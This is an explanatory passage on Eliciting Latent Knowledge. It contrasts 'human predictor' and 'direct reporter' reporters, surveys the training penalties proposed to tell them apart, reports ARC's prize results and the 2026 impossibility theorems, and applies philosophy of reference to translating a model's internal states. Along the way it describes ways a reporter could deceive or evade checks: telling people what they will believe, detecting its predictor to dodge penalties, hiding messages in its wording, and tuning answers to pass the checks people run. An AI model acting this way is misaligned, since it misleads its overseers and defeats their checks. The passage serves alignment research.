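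Even without label errors, a system may also be more likely to become a human predictor than a direct reporter. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out that a system whose main task already involves predicting people can reuse the machinery it uses for that task to predict their answers. It may have to build new machinery to translate its own picture of the world into their language.

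### Whose meaning and whose evidence

The two reporters defer to people differently, as the table below shows. The table is this reference's own, not one from the ELK literature. In it, a model has to answer the question "Is this ring gold?" The jewellers who label its training data have simple chemical tests, while the model has readings from a spectrometer, which can identify elements. In the lower row, the model's word "gold" also covers platinum.

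| | The answer uses people's evidence | The answer uses the model's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The question keeps people's meaning | Human predictor: answers yes if the jewellers' tests would convince them that the ring is gold | Direct reporter: answers yes if the spectrometer indicates gold |
| The question takes on the model's meaning | Answers yes if the jewellers' tests would convince them that the ring is gold or platinum | Answers yes if the spectrometer indicates gold or platinum |

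Both reporters in the upper row show semantic deference, since they use "gold" for what people use it for. The direct reporter defers in no other way, like the junior doctor who contradicts her seniors. The human predictor also answers as if it deferred epistemically, but it may only be reporting what people believe. In the vault example, the predictor's internal state may represent quite clearly that the diamond is gone, while the attached reporter answers that it is still there.

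The dispute about whether a model's internal state means "true" or "approved" arises here too, since the human predictor's word "gold" might mean "what jewellers would call gold". The table is based on the question that people asked, following Christiano and colleagues. On that reading, "yes" is a false answer to whether a missing diamond is still there, even if it is true in some private sense of the model's.

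### Attempts to improve the labels

Before trying to penalise human predictors, Christiano and colleagues consider labels that an onlooker could not supply. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the scene herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits number 9, and the onlookers check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and find nothing wrong. A reporter that predicted the onlookers' answer would get this scene wrong, while a direct reporter would get it right.

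But training might then produce a reporter that predicts what an ideal onlooker would answer after checking all one hundred. This reporter would match the operator's labels but miss any tampering that relied on a physical effect nobody knew about.

AI assistants could teach people about such effects before they label anything. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this could take much more computation than training the predictor did. In their example, a future system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train than one that only predicts how proteins fold. If computation is limited, the predictor could therefore know things that even well-assisted labellers did not.

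Other researchers hoped to use extra sensors or experiments to expose tampering. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes having an AI system help people design them. However, the center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists, among the situations a solution must handle, a vault whose camera and controls are connected to a convincing simulation instead of the real room, so no further experiment through them would reveal anything. The center suspected that better data alone could not solve ELK, and that training would have to take into account a model's internal structure as well as its answers.

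### Penalties and their counterexamples

Developers can account for a reporter's structure by adding a penalty for it to the error rate and training for the lowest total. If the labels are perfect, training favors the direct reporter even if its penalty is only slightly lower than the human predictor's. With the 2% of mistaken labels in the example, its penalty would have to be lower by more than 0.02, counting each mismatch as one error. Christiano and colleagues assume perfect labels and look for a penalty that is always higher for the human predictor.

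One candidate is complexity. A direct reporter seems simpler than a human predictor because it needs only a dictionary that locates each human concept in the AI's predictor, while a human predictor has to contain the whole human Bayes net, including how the concepts relate to each other. But the dictionary may keep growing as the AI's predictor gets larger, while the human net stays the same size. If the AI's predictor represents the world as fields, for instance, translating them into people may take many steps, through atoms, molecules and solid bodies.

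Christiano and colleagues work this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead at the next step. In their example, people in this world can see only the total number of live cells in large blocks, so they describe what they see as objects. One kind of object has size 5 and moves diagonally. Another has size 13 and moves in a straight line at twice the speed.

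The predictor models the cells, so a direct reporter must store the exact pattern of cells for every kind of object, and its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in those patterns. A human predictor needs only the rules for how the objects behave, and Christiano and colleagues expect the length of these rules to grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human predictor is simpler, so a penalty on complexity selects the wrong reporter.

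Developers could penalise computation time instead. A human predictor has to reason through the human net to answer even one question, while a direct reporter can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, a lookup may mean reading a very large number of them, with no fixed limit on the time this takes. Reasoning in the human net takes roughly constant time if the questions are not too hard.

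Christiano and colleagues thought this penalty was more promising than the earlier ones they had considered, because someone might find questions that do require hard reasoning in the human net. An encrypted message, for example, is hard to reason about, but it would not help because the direct reporter would probably fail on it too.

A different penalty relies on the order in which the predictor computes things. A human predictor needs the predicted video, which is computed last, while a direct reporter can use earlier variables, such as the position of the diamond. Suppose a thief puts up a screen with a picture of the diamond on it, and the screen rips some time after the thief has left. A direct reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft takes place, but a human predictor can't answer until the predictor has computed whether people will see the rip. Penalising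 reporters for using late variables should therefore favour the direct reporter.

The counterexample is a more careful thief, who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a diamond, then steals the real one only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people are bound to believe the diamond is safe, but it may still be stolen. A reporter could save time by answering that the diamond is safe as soon as it can establish either that it is or that people will think so. This shortcut gives correct answers on all the training scenes, but with the careful thief, the reporter will say the diamond is safe even if the thief steals it.

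Developers might also penalise reporters that work with many different predictors, since a direct reporter would work with only one, as a dictionary works for only one foreign language. A human predictor can work with any predictor that outputs a video. But it could evade the penalty by checking whether it was connected to the predictor it was trained with, and giving nonsense answers if it was not. This check adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of simple physical laws would.

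The last penalty compares answers across many scenes. Suppose the predictor knows that repeatedly accessing one part of the memory helps to corrupt the camera, while people have noticed the access but not its effect. When this access occurs, the predictor expects tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence of the diamond in 1%, whereas people would expect each in 1%. The diamond then looks safe in about half of these cases. Because people consider the two explanations equally likely, a human predictor reports tampering in about 25% of cases, a safe diamond in about 25%, and hardly ever both. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. A direct reporter's answers show no such gap, so this pattern might distinguish the human predictor from a direct reporter.

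A reporter could also learn which patterns people check for and adjust its answers to pass those checks. Christiano and colleagues did not consider this counterexample conclusive, because the adjustments might take more computation than translating would.

Each of these counterexamples describes a situation in which a method could fail, but gives no evidence about how often it would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can coherently describe even one such situation, because they fear that a method that works on today's systems could stop working on more capable ones without much warning. None of the penalties meets that standard, though a developer who only wanted to improve the odds might still use several of them. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution to the worst case exists.

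### What the prize added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies that could handle every counterexample it had published. Its *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Most proposals used approaches the center had already considered. It described a new or existing counterexample for each main family of proposals, though some of these counterexamples required more pessimistic assumptions than before.

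The most common idea among the prizewinners was to reward a reporter if its answers helped another AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A direct reporter's answers should contain more useful information about that state than a human predictor's. But a reporter can hide information in answers that people would accept. It might encode a message in its choice of wording, or in answers that nobody can check, such as claims about what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers can restrict the wording and avoid irrelevant questions, but any scene where tampering is possible has details that the video does not settle, and a reporter could hide information in its answers about those.

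Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should not change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. In a series of thefts, for example, the thief might put up a false picture in 1 second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. A direct reporter gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, whereas a human predictor reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond. To use this difference, developers need to tell when two situations are close, and the obvious way is to compare the predictor's internal states. This fails if the predictor stores information as sentences, because inserting the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes.

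Abram Demski proposed altering the predictor's internal state just enough to change one answer, letting the predictor recalculate everything that depends on the altered part, and asking people whether the reporter's other answers still made sense. A human predictor could pass this test by watching one small part of the predictor for signs of interference. If it found any, it would use them to identify which answer to change, then work out what people would expect to follow from that change.

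Other entrants proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. The first predictor would be simple enough for direct reporting to be the easiest strategy, and each later reporter would need only a small update. But a predictor may at some point start modelling the world in a completely new way alongside the old one. A direct reporter would then have to learn to translate the new model from scratch, and simulating people might be easier. Training could then produce a reporter that reports directly on whatever the predictor represents in the old way and predicts human answers about the rest. Such a reporter could have a long record of honest answers and still mislead people about the newest things the predictor had learned.

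### Truthful answers and honest ones

Four years later, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) put the problem into mathematical form. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added variables for an agent's decisions and rewards. In one example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The reports do not include sunshine, so the system has to infer it. The developers have only the same reports, so they cannot reward an answer about sunshine according to whether the sun was shining.

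Friedl and colleagues separate two standards that the words "correct answer" can run together. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if y is the most probable value of Y in the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent observes. In symbols, y is honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations)

for every possible value ŷ, where Pr_A stands for the agent's own probabilities. A system that gives rain a probability of 40%, sun 35% and fog 25% therefore answers honestly if it answers "rain", even though it thinks rain is more likely not to have fallen. A policy, or rule for giving answers, counts as honest only if every answer it produces is honest, and likewise for an agent.

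They illustrate the difference with two football referees. One relies on assistants who are right about offside 99% of the time. When the assistants make a mistake and the referee repeats it, the referee is honest but not truthful. The other referee's assistants are always right, but the referee wrongly believes they were bribed and overrules a correct call. This referee is also honest but not truthful, because of a bad model of the world rather than bad information.

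Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which an agent's honest policies are exactly its truthful ones. If the agent's observations determine the value of Y in the true model of the environment, then above some level of capability its best guess about Y is always correct. The proof relies on a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that any agent that performs nearly optimally under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have a nearly accurate causal model of it. As the agent's model improves, the probability it assigns to the true value of Y approaches 1. Once that probability passes one half, no other value can be the agent's best guess.

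The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the agent makes a single decision that affects nothing except its reward. This condition fits a system that only answers questions more closely than it fits one that also operates a vault.

Even if honest and truthful answers coincide, rewarding true answers in training may not be enough to keep a model honest afterward. Economists have ways to get honest reports from people who want a reward. In a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. But as Friedl and colleagues point out, the auctioneer has to hand over the item. In ELK, the model must keep answering honestly after training, when no reward depends on its answers.

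### What the theorems prove

The other two theorems concern the evaluator, which checks the answers during training and may be a person, a program or a person with AI assistance. It rewards an answer that matches its own best guess. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that answers with the evaluator's best guess an "evaluation simulator". When the evaluator is a group of people, the evaluation simulator is the human predictor.

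Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator that makes learnable mistakes in training, which are cases where the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. Learnable mistakes include always taking the glass copies for diamonds, but not random slips of the finger. If the evaluator makes such mistakes, every agent that is optimal by the standard of its training is dishonest, because it scores highest on those questions by giving answers it does not believe.

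This result applies only to agents that earn the highest reward available. The direct reporter in the invented example matches 98% of the labels, so it is not optimal and the theorem does not apply to it. A real training run may stop short of the optimum and could still produce something like a direct reporter.

The theorem also doesn't determine what an optimal agent does outside training. Friedl and colleagues describe such an agent as an evaluation simulator, but their formal version requires it to be optimal only under training conditions. A reporter that repeated people's mistake about glass copies and otherwise answered from its own knowledge would also match all 10,000 labels. It would be honest about the 300 harder scenes, though dishonest about the copies.

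In Theorem 5.2, the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes some under other conditions. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels all the training examples accurately. Later the model sees code with deliberately hidden faults that the engineer would miss. The questions "Is the code correct?" and "Would the engineer call it correct?" had the same answers throughout training, but they have different answers for this code.

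The theorem also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training. The proof compares an honest agent, which aims to give true answers, with an evaluation simulator, which aims to match the evaluator. Both perform optimally in training, so the strategy may produce the simulator instead of the honest agent.

The theorem concludes only that the strategy may produce the evaluation simulator, not that it must or probably will. This "may" comes from the assumption that the strategy is indifferent between two agents, which the paper defines as meaning that, for all the developers know, it may produce either of them. The proof adds that the evaluation simulator is always among the agents that do perfectly in training, even when every label is correct. The "impossibility" in the paper's title refers to the impossibility of guaranteeing that the strategy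 won't produce the simulator.

The abstract makes a slightly stronger claim, that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But two agents that earn the same reward may not be equally easy for a network to learn. If a network's design made direct reporting much easier to learn than simulating people, training might reliably produce direct reporters even though the reward depended only on their answers. Such a strategy would not be indifferent, so Theorem 5.2 would not apply to it. The penalties on complexity, time and late variables are all meant to make training favour the direct reporter in this way, and the theorem does not rule out one of them succeeding.

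Friedl and colleagues also make two assumptions that leave out the question of meaning. They assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment, which excludes ontology mismatch, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of those variables in a language that the agent and the developers share. They acknowledge both limits and ask what an honest answer would be if the variable matched nothing in the agent's model. Yet *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the Alignment Research Center's ELK research in 2021, describes learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a person's as the core difficulty. Friedl and colleagues' theorems show that a serious problem remains even when that difficulty is solved.

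The theorems compare only the two reporters in the table's upper row, which both use people's meaning. Training can fail to distinguish between the rows as well as between the columns. If the training data contains no platinum rings, a model whose word "gold" also covers platinum can match every label that a direct reporter matches. If this model later calls a platinum ring gold, we can't use the definition of honesty to judge its answer until someone has settled which variable the question refers to.

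## Which translation of the model's states into human words is correct

A direct reporter needs a dictionary that links a model's internal states to human words. In the rings example, one dictionary links "gold" to the model's category for gold, and another links it to a category that also covers platinum. It may be unclear which dictionary is correct, because many of them fit everything people have told the model. There may also be no exactly correct dictionary, because nothing in the model matches the human word.

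### Scrambled meanings

In 1975 Putnam used gold and elms to argue that the world outside a speaker's head helps fix what her words refer to. A few years later he argued that, on a common picture of language, nothing could fix what words refer to, because someone can reassign the meanings of all the words in a language at once without changing which sentences are true.

Suppose a small world contains only a diamond, a camera and a thief. The diamond and the camera are in the vault, the thief is outside, and the camera points at the diamond. An interpreter could scramble the words like this:

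| Words | Ordinary meaning | Scrambled meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | the diamond | the thief |
| "the thief" | the thief | the camera |
| "the camera" | the camera | the diamond |
| "is in the vault" | true of the diamond and the camera | true of the thief and the diamond |
| "points at" | relates the camera to the diamond | relates the diamond to the thief |

On the scrambled reading, "the diamond" refers to the thief, "the thief" refers to the camera, and "is in the vault" means "is either the thief or the diamond." "The diamond is in the vault" is therefore still true, and "The thief is in the vault" is still false. Every other sentence built from these words also keeps its truth value. Three objects allow six assignments of this kind, including the ordinary one, and ten objects allow 3,628,800. Somebody who knew only which sentences were true could not tell which assignment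 the speakers were using.

An interpreter can also choose meanings that make false beliefs count as true. If the thief has secretly taken the diamond, people will still believe that it is in the vault. Their belief counts as true if the interpreter takes "is in the vault" to apply to the diamond and the camera wherever they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* sets out Putnam's general argument. Putnam assumed a consistent theory that has passed every conceivable test and correctly implies that the world is infinite. A theorem of logic guarantees that such a theory is true on some interpretation that uses exactly as many objects as the world contains. Replacing each of those objects with a different real thing gives an interpretation on which the theory is true of the world. Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to suppose that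 an ideal theory might be false.

The philosopher David Lewis found this conclusion incredible, and in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) he blamed it on the assumption that words refer to whatever would make the speakers' beliefs true. This assumption works well for a single new name. A detective can introduce "Jack the Ripper" as the name of whoever committed certain murders, because "murder" and his other words already refer to things. But if people introduced all their words this way at once, almost any world with enough things in it could make almost any consistent theory true. Lewis concluded that something else must constrain reference.

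### A dictionary that agrees with the teacher

Training a reporter raises the same problem. People supply answers, and the reporter must interpret the predictor's internal state in a way that fits them. A translator between two human languages can ask speakers of both whether she has understood them, but the reporter can't check its interpretation with the predictor this way. It can therefore adopt an interpretation that makes people's answers come out true.

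Such a reporter may differ from the human predictor in the ELK report because it does read its answers off the model's state. It never misreports that state by its own dictionary, and its only error is that the dictionary translates the state into the wrong human words.

Some wrong dictionaries match people's labels by chance. Suppose the predictor has a million independent features, each equally likely to be on or off, and the dictionary links "the diamond is there" to one of them. After people label 10 scenes, about 977 features will match every label by chance. After 30 scenes, there is less than one chance in a thousand that any will. But if the dictionary can also count the diamond as present when exactly one of a pair of features is on, about 466 of the roughly 500 billion pairs will match all 30 labels by chance. The more complicated the dictionaries a reporter may use, the more labels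 it takes to rule out those that match by chance.

More labels of the same kind will not eliminate the other dictionaries that match, because the match is systematic. A predictor that models the people watching the vault may represent what they will believe. If the reporter translates "people will believe that the diamond is there" as "the diamond is there", it will match every label that people provide.

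A reporter could even make a new dictionary for each question. It would predict which answer people would accept, then search for an interpretation of the predictor's state that made this answer true. Kurt Gödel's 1930 completeness theorem shows that any consistent set of sentences in a standard formal language is true under some interpretation, so the search would often succeed if the state were large enough.

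Checking that the answers depend on the predictor's state would not expose every bad reporter. The Alignment Research Center describes a reporter that uses the state only as a source of random numbers. It randomly picks one of the situations that people would think possible after seeing the video and answers as if it were real. Its answers change with the predictor's state and always fit the video, but carry no information about what the predictor represents.

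### What the model believes and what is true

The reporter should state what the predictor believes, using words as people intend them. This is a better standard than agreement with people. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, the reporter's answers should be honest, even where the predictor's mistakes keep them from being truthful. Applying this standard requires first choosing a dictionary that translates the predictor's states into human words.

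There are good reasons for a reporter to state what the predictor believes, even when the belief is false. A reporter that corrected the predictor's mistakes would have to investigate the vault better than the predictor did, and people would then need a way to check the reporter. It would also hide those mistakes from people, who need to know what a system believes will happen, including when it is wrong, to tell whether it is trying to do what they asked.

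However, training on ordinary labels rewards a translation for matching the truth. Suppose people label 10,000 scenes perfectly and the predictor is wrong about 100 of them. A faithful translation of its beliefs matches only 9,900 labels, while a translation that distorts the predictor's meaning in just those 100 cases matches them all. Training can therefore favour a wrong translation even when every label is correct.

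Developers could instead get labels from researchers who study how networks work internally. These experts would say what each part they label represents in the predictor, and the reporter would learn to imitate them, starting with small parts and moving on to larger ones. This would reward the reporter for using the predictor's structure. But the reporter would also learn any systematic mistakes the experts made, and the method requires experts who can already interpret a fair amount of the network.

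### Natural meanings

Lewis found his missing constraint in the things words refer to. Most collections of things are arbitrary, like his example of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. A few, such as the class of silver things, are natural because they reflect real similarities. Lewis held that the correct interpretation best balances giving words natural meanings against making the speakers' beliefs true. A word can still have an unnatural meaning, as "grue" does, if there is good reason for it. In the small world, being located in the vault is a much more natural meaning for "is in the vault" than being either the thief or the diamond.

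Putnam objected that any proposal like this is "just more theory". If people add "words refer to natural things" to their beliefs, an interpreter can reinterpret "natural" and "refer" along with everything else. Lewis replied that the interpretation must actually use natural things, whatever anybody says about it, and that making a sentence about naturalness come out true is not enough to meet this constraint. He admitted that a sceptic can always ask what the words in this reply refer to, and so never lose the argument. But he thought that this was a fact about the rules of debate and did not show that the reply was wrong.

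If developers add the statement "'diamond' refers to diamonds" to the training data, the reporter can fit that statement while using a scrambled dictionary, just as it can fit any other label. If they instead change the training process to penalise unnatural dictionaries, the penalty applies to the dictionary itself.

Such a penalty needs a measure of naturalness. Lewis thought that the most natural properties were those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and that other properties were less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these. A training process cannot compare a dictionary with physics directly, but it can measure the dictionary's length in terms of the network's own features. This is the complexity penalty that the ELK report considered, and it can select a human predictor if the correct dictionary is long.

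Lewis did not expect his constraint to settle everything. He thought whole rabbits were at most slightly better candidates for the meaning of "rabbit" than connected rabbit parts. The choice between these meanings would rarely matter to someone guarding a vault, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also connected rabbit parts.

### Causes and interventions

Many philosophers would say that "diamond" refers to diamonds because diamonds caused people to use the word. Putnam had relied on causal connections himself, but according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *the incoherence of metaphysical realism*, he came to see causality as just another relation that needs interpretation. Lewis's reply works here too, because the word has to actually stand in the right causal relation to diamonds, and a true sentence containing the word "cause" is not enough.

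Knowing what actually causes a model's state still leaves more than one possible translation. A diamond on the pedestal causes the predictor to represent both that a diamond is there and that the camera shows one. To tell these representations apart, people need scenes in which the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, such as a theft they have staged themselves.

Researchers can also guess that a network follows a certain algorithm and look for the internal state that corresponds to one of the algorithm's variables. They then copy that state from the network's processing of one input into its processing of another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This causal test looks much harder to pass than agreement with labels, because the state has to affect the output.

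Yet Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that passing the intervention test shows nothing if researchers may use any map, however complicated, between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. Under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm for the task it performs, some map matches the two. They also tested language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, on a task that involved reading about two friends, one of whom gives something to the other, and naming the recipient. With a complicated enough map, these models passed the intervention test perfectly.

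This result closely resembles Putnam's, and the usual remedy resembles Lewis's. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which read each variable off a fixed direction in the network's activity. The proof does not work for these maps. In a model with 410 million parameters, a linear map came close to passing the test only after the model was fully trained. But there is growing evidence that networks store some information in other ways, so the restriction could also exclude the correct dictionary. Testing on new scenes is another safeguard, because the theorem does not guarantee that a map found from some inputs will work on others.

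Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are", then add a neuron that registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but affects nothing else in the model. A direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb both responds to gender and changes the verb. Copying values along it makes the model appear to use "is" for a man and "are" for a woman, although the model never does this. The same search method found spurious features of this kind in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Similarly, a feature that seems to carry the predictor's belief about the diamond might combine one direction that registers something else with another that changes the answer.

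### How a representation arose

The history of a representation can help determine what it refers to when its structure alone does not. A diagram of a small body circling a large one could represent either a planet and its star or an electron and a nucleus in an old model of the atom. The name "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and other people learned it from them.

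Developers could trace a representation in a similar way. They could save copies of a network throughout training, notice when a new feature appears, and record which data the network was training on at the time. If they planned the order of the training data, they would know roughly which features to expect. They could also interpret a network while it was still simple, then try to track each feature as the network grew.

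This should eliminate most scrambled dictionaries, because nothing in training would explain why a feature for eggs means "diamond". It is less helpful for choosing between similar translations. A feature for diamonds and a feature for pictures of diamonds might both appear when the network first learned from videos of diamonds. Features can also take on new uses, as feathers did in evolution, and a network might replace its whole way of modelling the world too quickly for anyone to follow.

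Putnam's wildest reinterpretations therefore pose little threat to ELK in practice, because penalties on complexity, interventions and training records all count against them. The rival translation that can survive all three tests is the one that worried Christiano and colleagues from the start, which reports what people will believe about the diamond. Such beliefs are fairly natural to represent, diamonds normally cause them, and tracking them helps a network that learns from human writing.

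### When nothing matches exactly

The other difficulty is ontology mismatch, where people's categories differ from a model's and there is no simple way to translate between them. Christiano and colleagues give the example of people who think in terms of solid objects and a model that represents the world in terms of atoms. In another example, a model predicts a society's future from principles about how ideas spread, without representing any individual person. They find such tidy cases useful but worry most about messy ones, where the model's computation doesn't divide into anything people would recognise as concepts.

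Christiano and colleagues came to this problem through a proposal to let people use the model's knowledge. An algorithm would search for the changes to people's own picture of the world that most improved their predictions, and people would then label the training scenes using the improved picture. But the best picture might contain no diamonds or robbers. People could then use it to predict the video but not to tell whether the diamond was safe. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a program that simulates our universe. People might eventually find the part of the code that corresponds to a diamond, and the match might seem obvious once found, but they would still need some general way to tell that it was the right one.

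A translation from statements about atoms to statements about diamonds may be very long, but it can still be accurate. A worse mismatch arises when the human word belongs to a mistaken theory. People then have a word for which the model has no category, which is the reverse of alien content.

### Bad air

Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that flu comes from miasma, or harmful air. These people question a model that has learned that viruses cause flu. Ten people fall ill after a party, and somebody asks the model whether there was miasma at the party.

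Christiano and colleagues would want the model to say yes. Something real makes people fall ill together, and people can often tell confidently when it has done so. Those people call it miasma, so the model should too.

Now suppose a bioterrorist got hold of the guest list and poisoned everyone on it. The partygoers fall ill in the same pattern, and people again conclude that there was miasma. This time the model should output "no", because the poisoner reproduced the usual pattern only by coincidence. A human predictor would output "yes" in both cases.

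The model would not have to explain germs to anyone. Christiano and colleagues also say they would never count a wrong answer about miasma as clear evidence that a training method had failed. People's idea of miasma is too crude to support unambiguous claims, and working out what a model should say about it is a problem for philosophers, not machine learning.

Their answer works less well when someone asks follow-up questions. If she asks whether opening the windows would have helped, the answer is probably yes, whether the air contained miasma or a virus. But if she asks whether burning incense would have driven the miasma away, the answer is yes according to her theory, even though incense would not have affected the virus. She may well buy incense after hearing that there was miasma at the party.

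### Phlogiston and mass

Historians of science face a similar problem with abandoned theories. In the eighteenth century, many chemists thought that things released a substance called phlogiston when they burned. Joseph Priestley produced a gas in which candles burned brightly, and he called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it was air without phlogiston. The gas was oxygen, and phlogiston does not exist.

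The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" did not always refer to the same thing. When Priestley described how it felt to breathe the gas he had made, he was referring to oxygen, so what he said could be true. But he was referring to nothing when he used the phrase for whatever remains after phlogiston leaves the air. Kitcher held that what an expression refers to each time depends on what led the speaker to use it.

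On this view, a model asked whether miasma was present should consider why the person is asking. If she wants to know about whatever made these ten people ill, "miasma" refers to the virus in the air, and the answer is yes. If she wants to know whether there was a vapour from rotting matter, the answer is no.

Hartry Field's theory of partial reference would make "ave" refer partly to birds and partly to flying things. He developed it for the word "mass". Physicists since Einstein have distinguished an object's rest mass, which does not depend on its speed, from its relativistic mass, which does. At 60% of the speed of light, an object with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. Newton believed that mass did not depend on speed, which is true of rest mass. He also believed that momentum was mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass. Field thought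 that nothing made Newton's word refer to one quantity rather than the other, so it referred partly to each. On his theory, a claim Newton made about mass is true if it is true of both quantities.

"Miasma" might likewise refer partly to the virus and partly to the air that carries it. On both readings, there was miasma at the party. But if the air is clean an hour after somebody airs the room and the virus is still on the door handles, "There is still miasma in the room" is neither true nor false. Lewis accepts this indeterminacy as moderate, because the rival interpretations have so much in common. He also thinks an imperfect fit can be good enough. "Jack the Ripper" can refer to the person who comes closer than anyone else to fitting the detective's description.

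### What the model should say

The views in the earlier sections disagree about the guests with flu:

| View of what the word answers to | Was there miasma at the party? |
|---|---|
| An agreed expert definition, such as "a vapour from rotting matter" | No, since no such vapour was present |
| The nature of whatever people named, as with "water" | Yes, and miasma has turned out to be a virus |
| Later usage as well as present usage | Unsettled, if people could reasonably keep the word or drop it once they learn about germs |
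| What the speakers are disposed to revise | Yes if they would say they had found out what miasma is, and no if they would say there is no such thing |

Pure externalists would look to a word's causal history, but that may not lead to a single thing. People blamed miasma for cholera, which spreads mainly through water, and for malaria, which mosquitoes carry. If the history of "miasma" connects it to both causes, the word may not refer to either one in particular. Later speakers could have kept the word or dropped it. Doctors kept "malaria", which comes from the Italian for "bad air", but stopped using "miasma" to explain disease.

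On one view, a model's own training determines what its states mean. Training would probably give the model a state that tracks the virus, because this helps to predict who falls ill. The model might also have a state that tracks what people call miasma. Neither state means "miasma", so we can use this view to work out what the model can honestly report, but not which report answers the question.

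The model could also reject the question's premise. It might reply that bad air doesn't cause flu, and that one guest brought a virus that the others caught. This is more useful than a plain no, which could leave people thinking there was nothing to catch, and more accurate than a plain yes, which could lead them to buy incense to prevent flu.

Training would discourage this reply, because people who believe in miasma would mark it wrong and "yes" right, whichever theory of meaning is correct. Developers who want a model to correct its users' assumptions would have to allow such answers, for instance by not penalising an answer just because it denies something the question assumed.

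### Chairs and strawberries

Christiano and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by leaving out borderline cases, an approach they call narrow elicitation. The model only has to answer questions whose answers would be unambiguous to someone who knew what was happening, and it doesn't have to explain new concepts.

In one of the paper's examples, a model describes the world in terms of constantly changing physical fields. Someone asks it whether she is sitting on the same chair as a minute ago. The model's description may contain no lasting objects, but the right answer is yes, because people explain why the chair looks the same by saying that it is the same chair.

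If someone had instead secretly swapped the chair at 7:05 for one that looked identical, it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. If someone replaced the chair bit by bit between 7:05 and 7:06, people could argue about whether it was the same chair, but the claim that nothing happened to it would still be wrong. The model therefore doesn't need to solve the puzzle about identity, as long as it gives the right sort of explanation for what people see.

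In another example, people tell a system to put a strawberry on a plate. If it assembles one from atoms, people can ask where the object came from, without needing the model to determine whether it counts as a strawberry. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to plants that existed before the system did anything unusual. The assembled one has no such history. The model's answer may indicate only that something happened that people would not understand, but that is enough to warn them.

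Christiano and colleagues apply the same test to people. If someone asks Bob for a random number and he picks 7, the model may describe his choice as random, even if tiny machines in his brain influenced it. But if machines have replaced the part of his brain that remembers facts, it would be wrong to say he calls Paris the capital of France because he learned it at school.

### Whether narrow questions are enough

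Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough to make powerful AI safe to use, since people can leave the hard questions to wiser successors, as in the chain of delegates. Borderline cases should not matter much, because if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. They assume that keeping people safe is fairly easy, even for a system that is also pursuing complicated plans, and that people can accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to decide what they want.

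The approach is useful as a cautious rule because a system that acts only when the answer to "Will everyone be alive and well?" is clearly yes does not need a theory of miasma or of what counts as a strawberry.

But unclear cases can also result from progress. In the twentieth century, ventilators let doctors keep a patient's heart beating after her brain had stopped working, and it became unclear whether she was alive. A system that treated this ambiguity as a sign of disaster might have rejected ventilators. People might accept such losses for a while in return for safety, but the rule would then slow medicine down as well as prevent harm.

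It can also be hard to tell that a case is unclear. Suppose a robotic surgeon could rebuild a dog as its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs would all work, and its owner would think "Is the dog healthy?" had an obvious answer. But the dog would starve, because its enzymes would no longer fit the molecules in ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be as good as the original. A model that gave no answer for any situation unlike those in its training would also give none when the dog was moved to a new room. Telling which changes matter requires some information about what people want from dogs and diamonds, even though the questions do not mention it.

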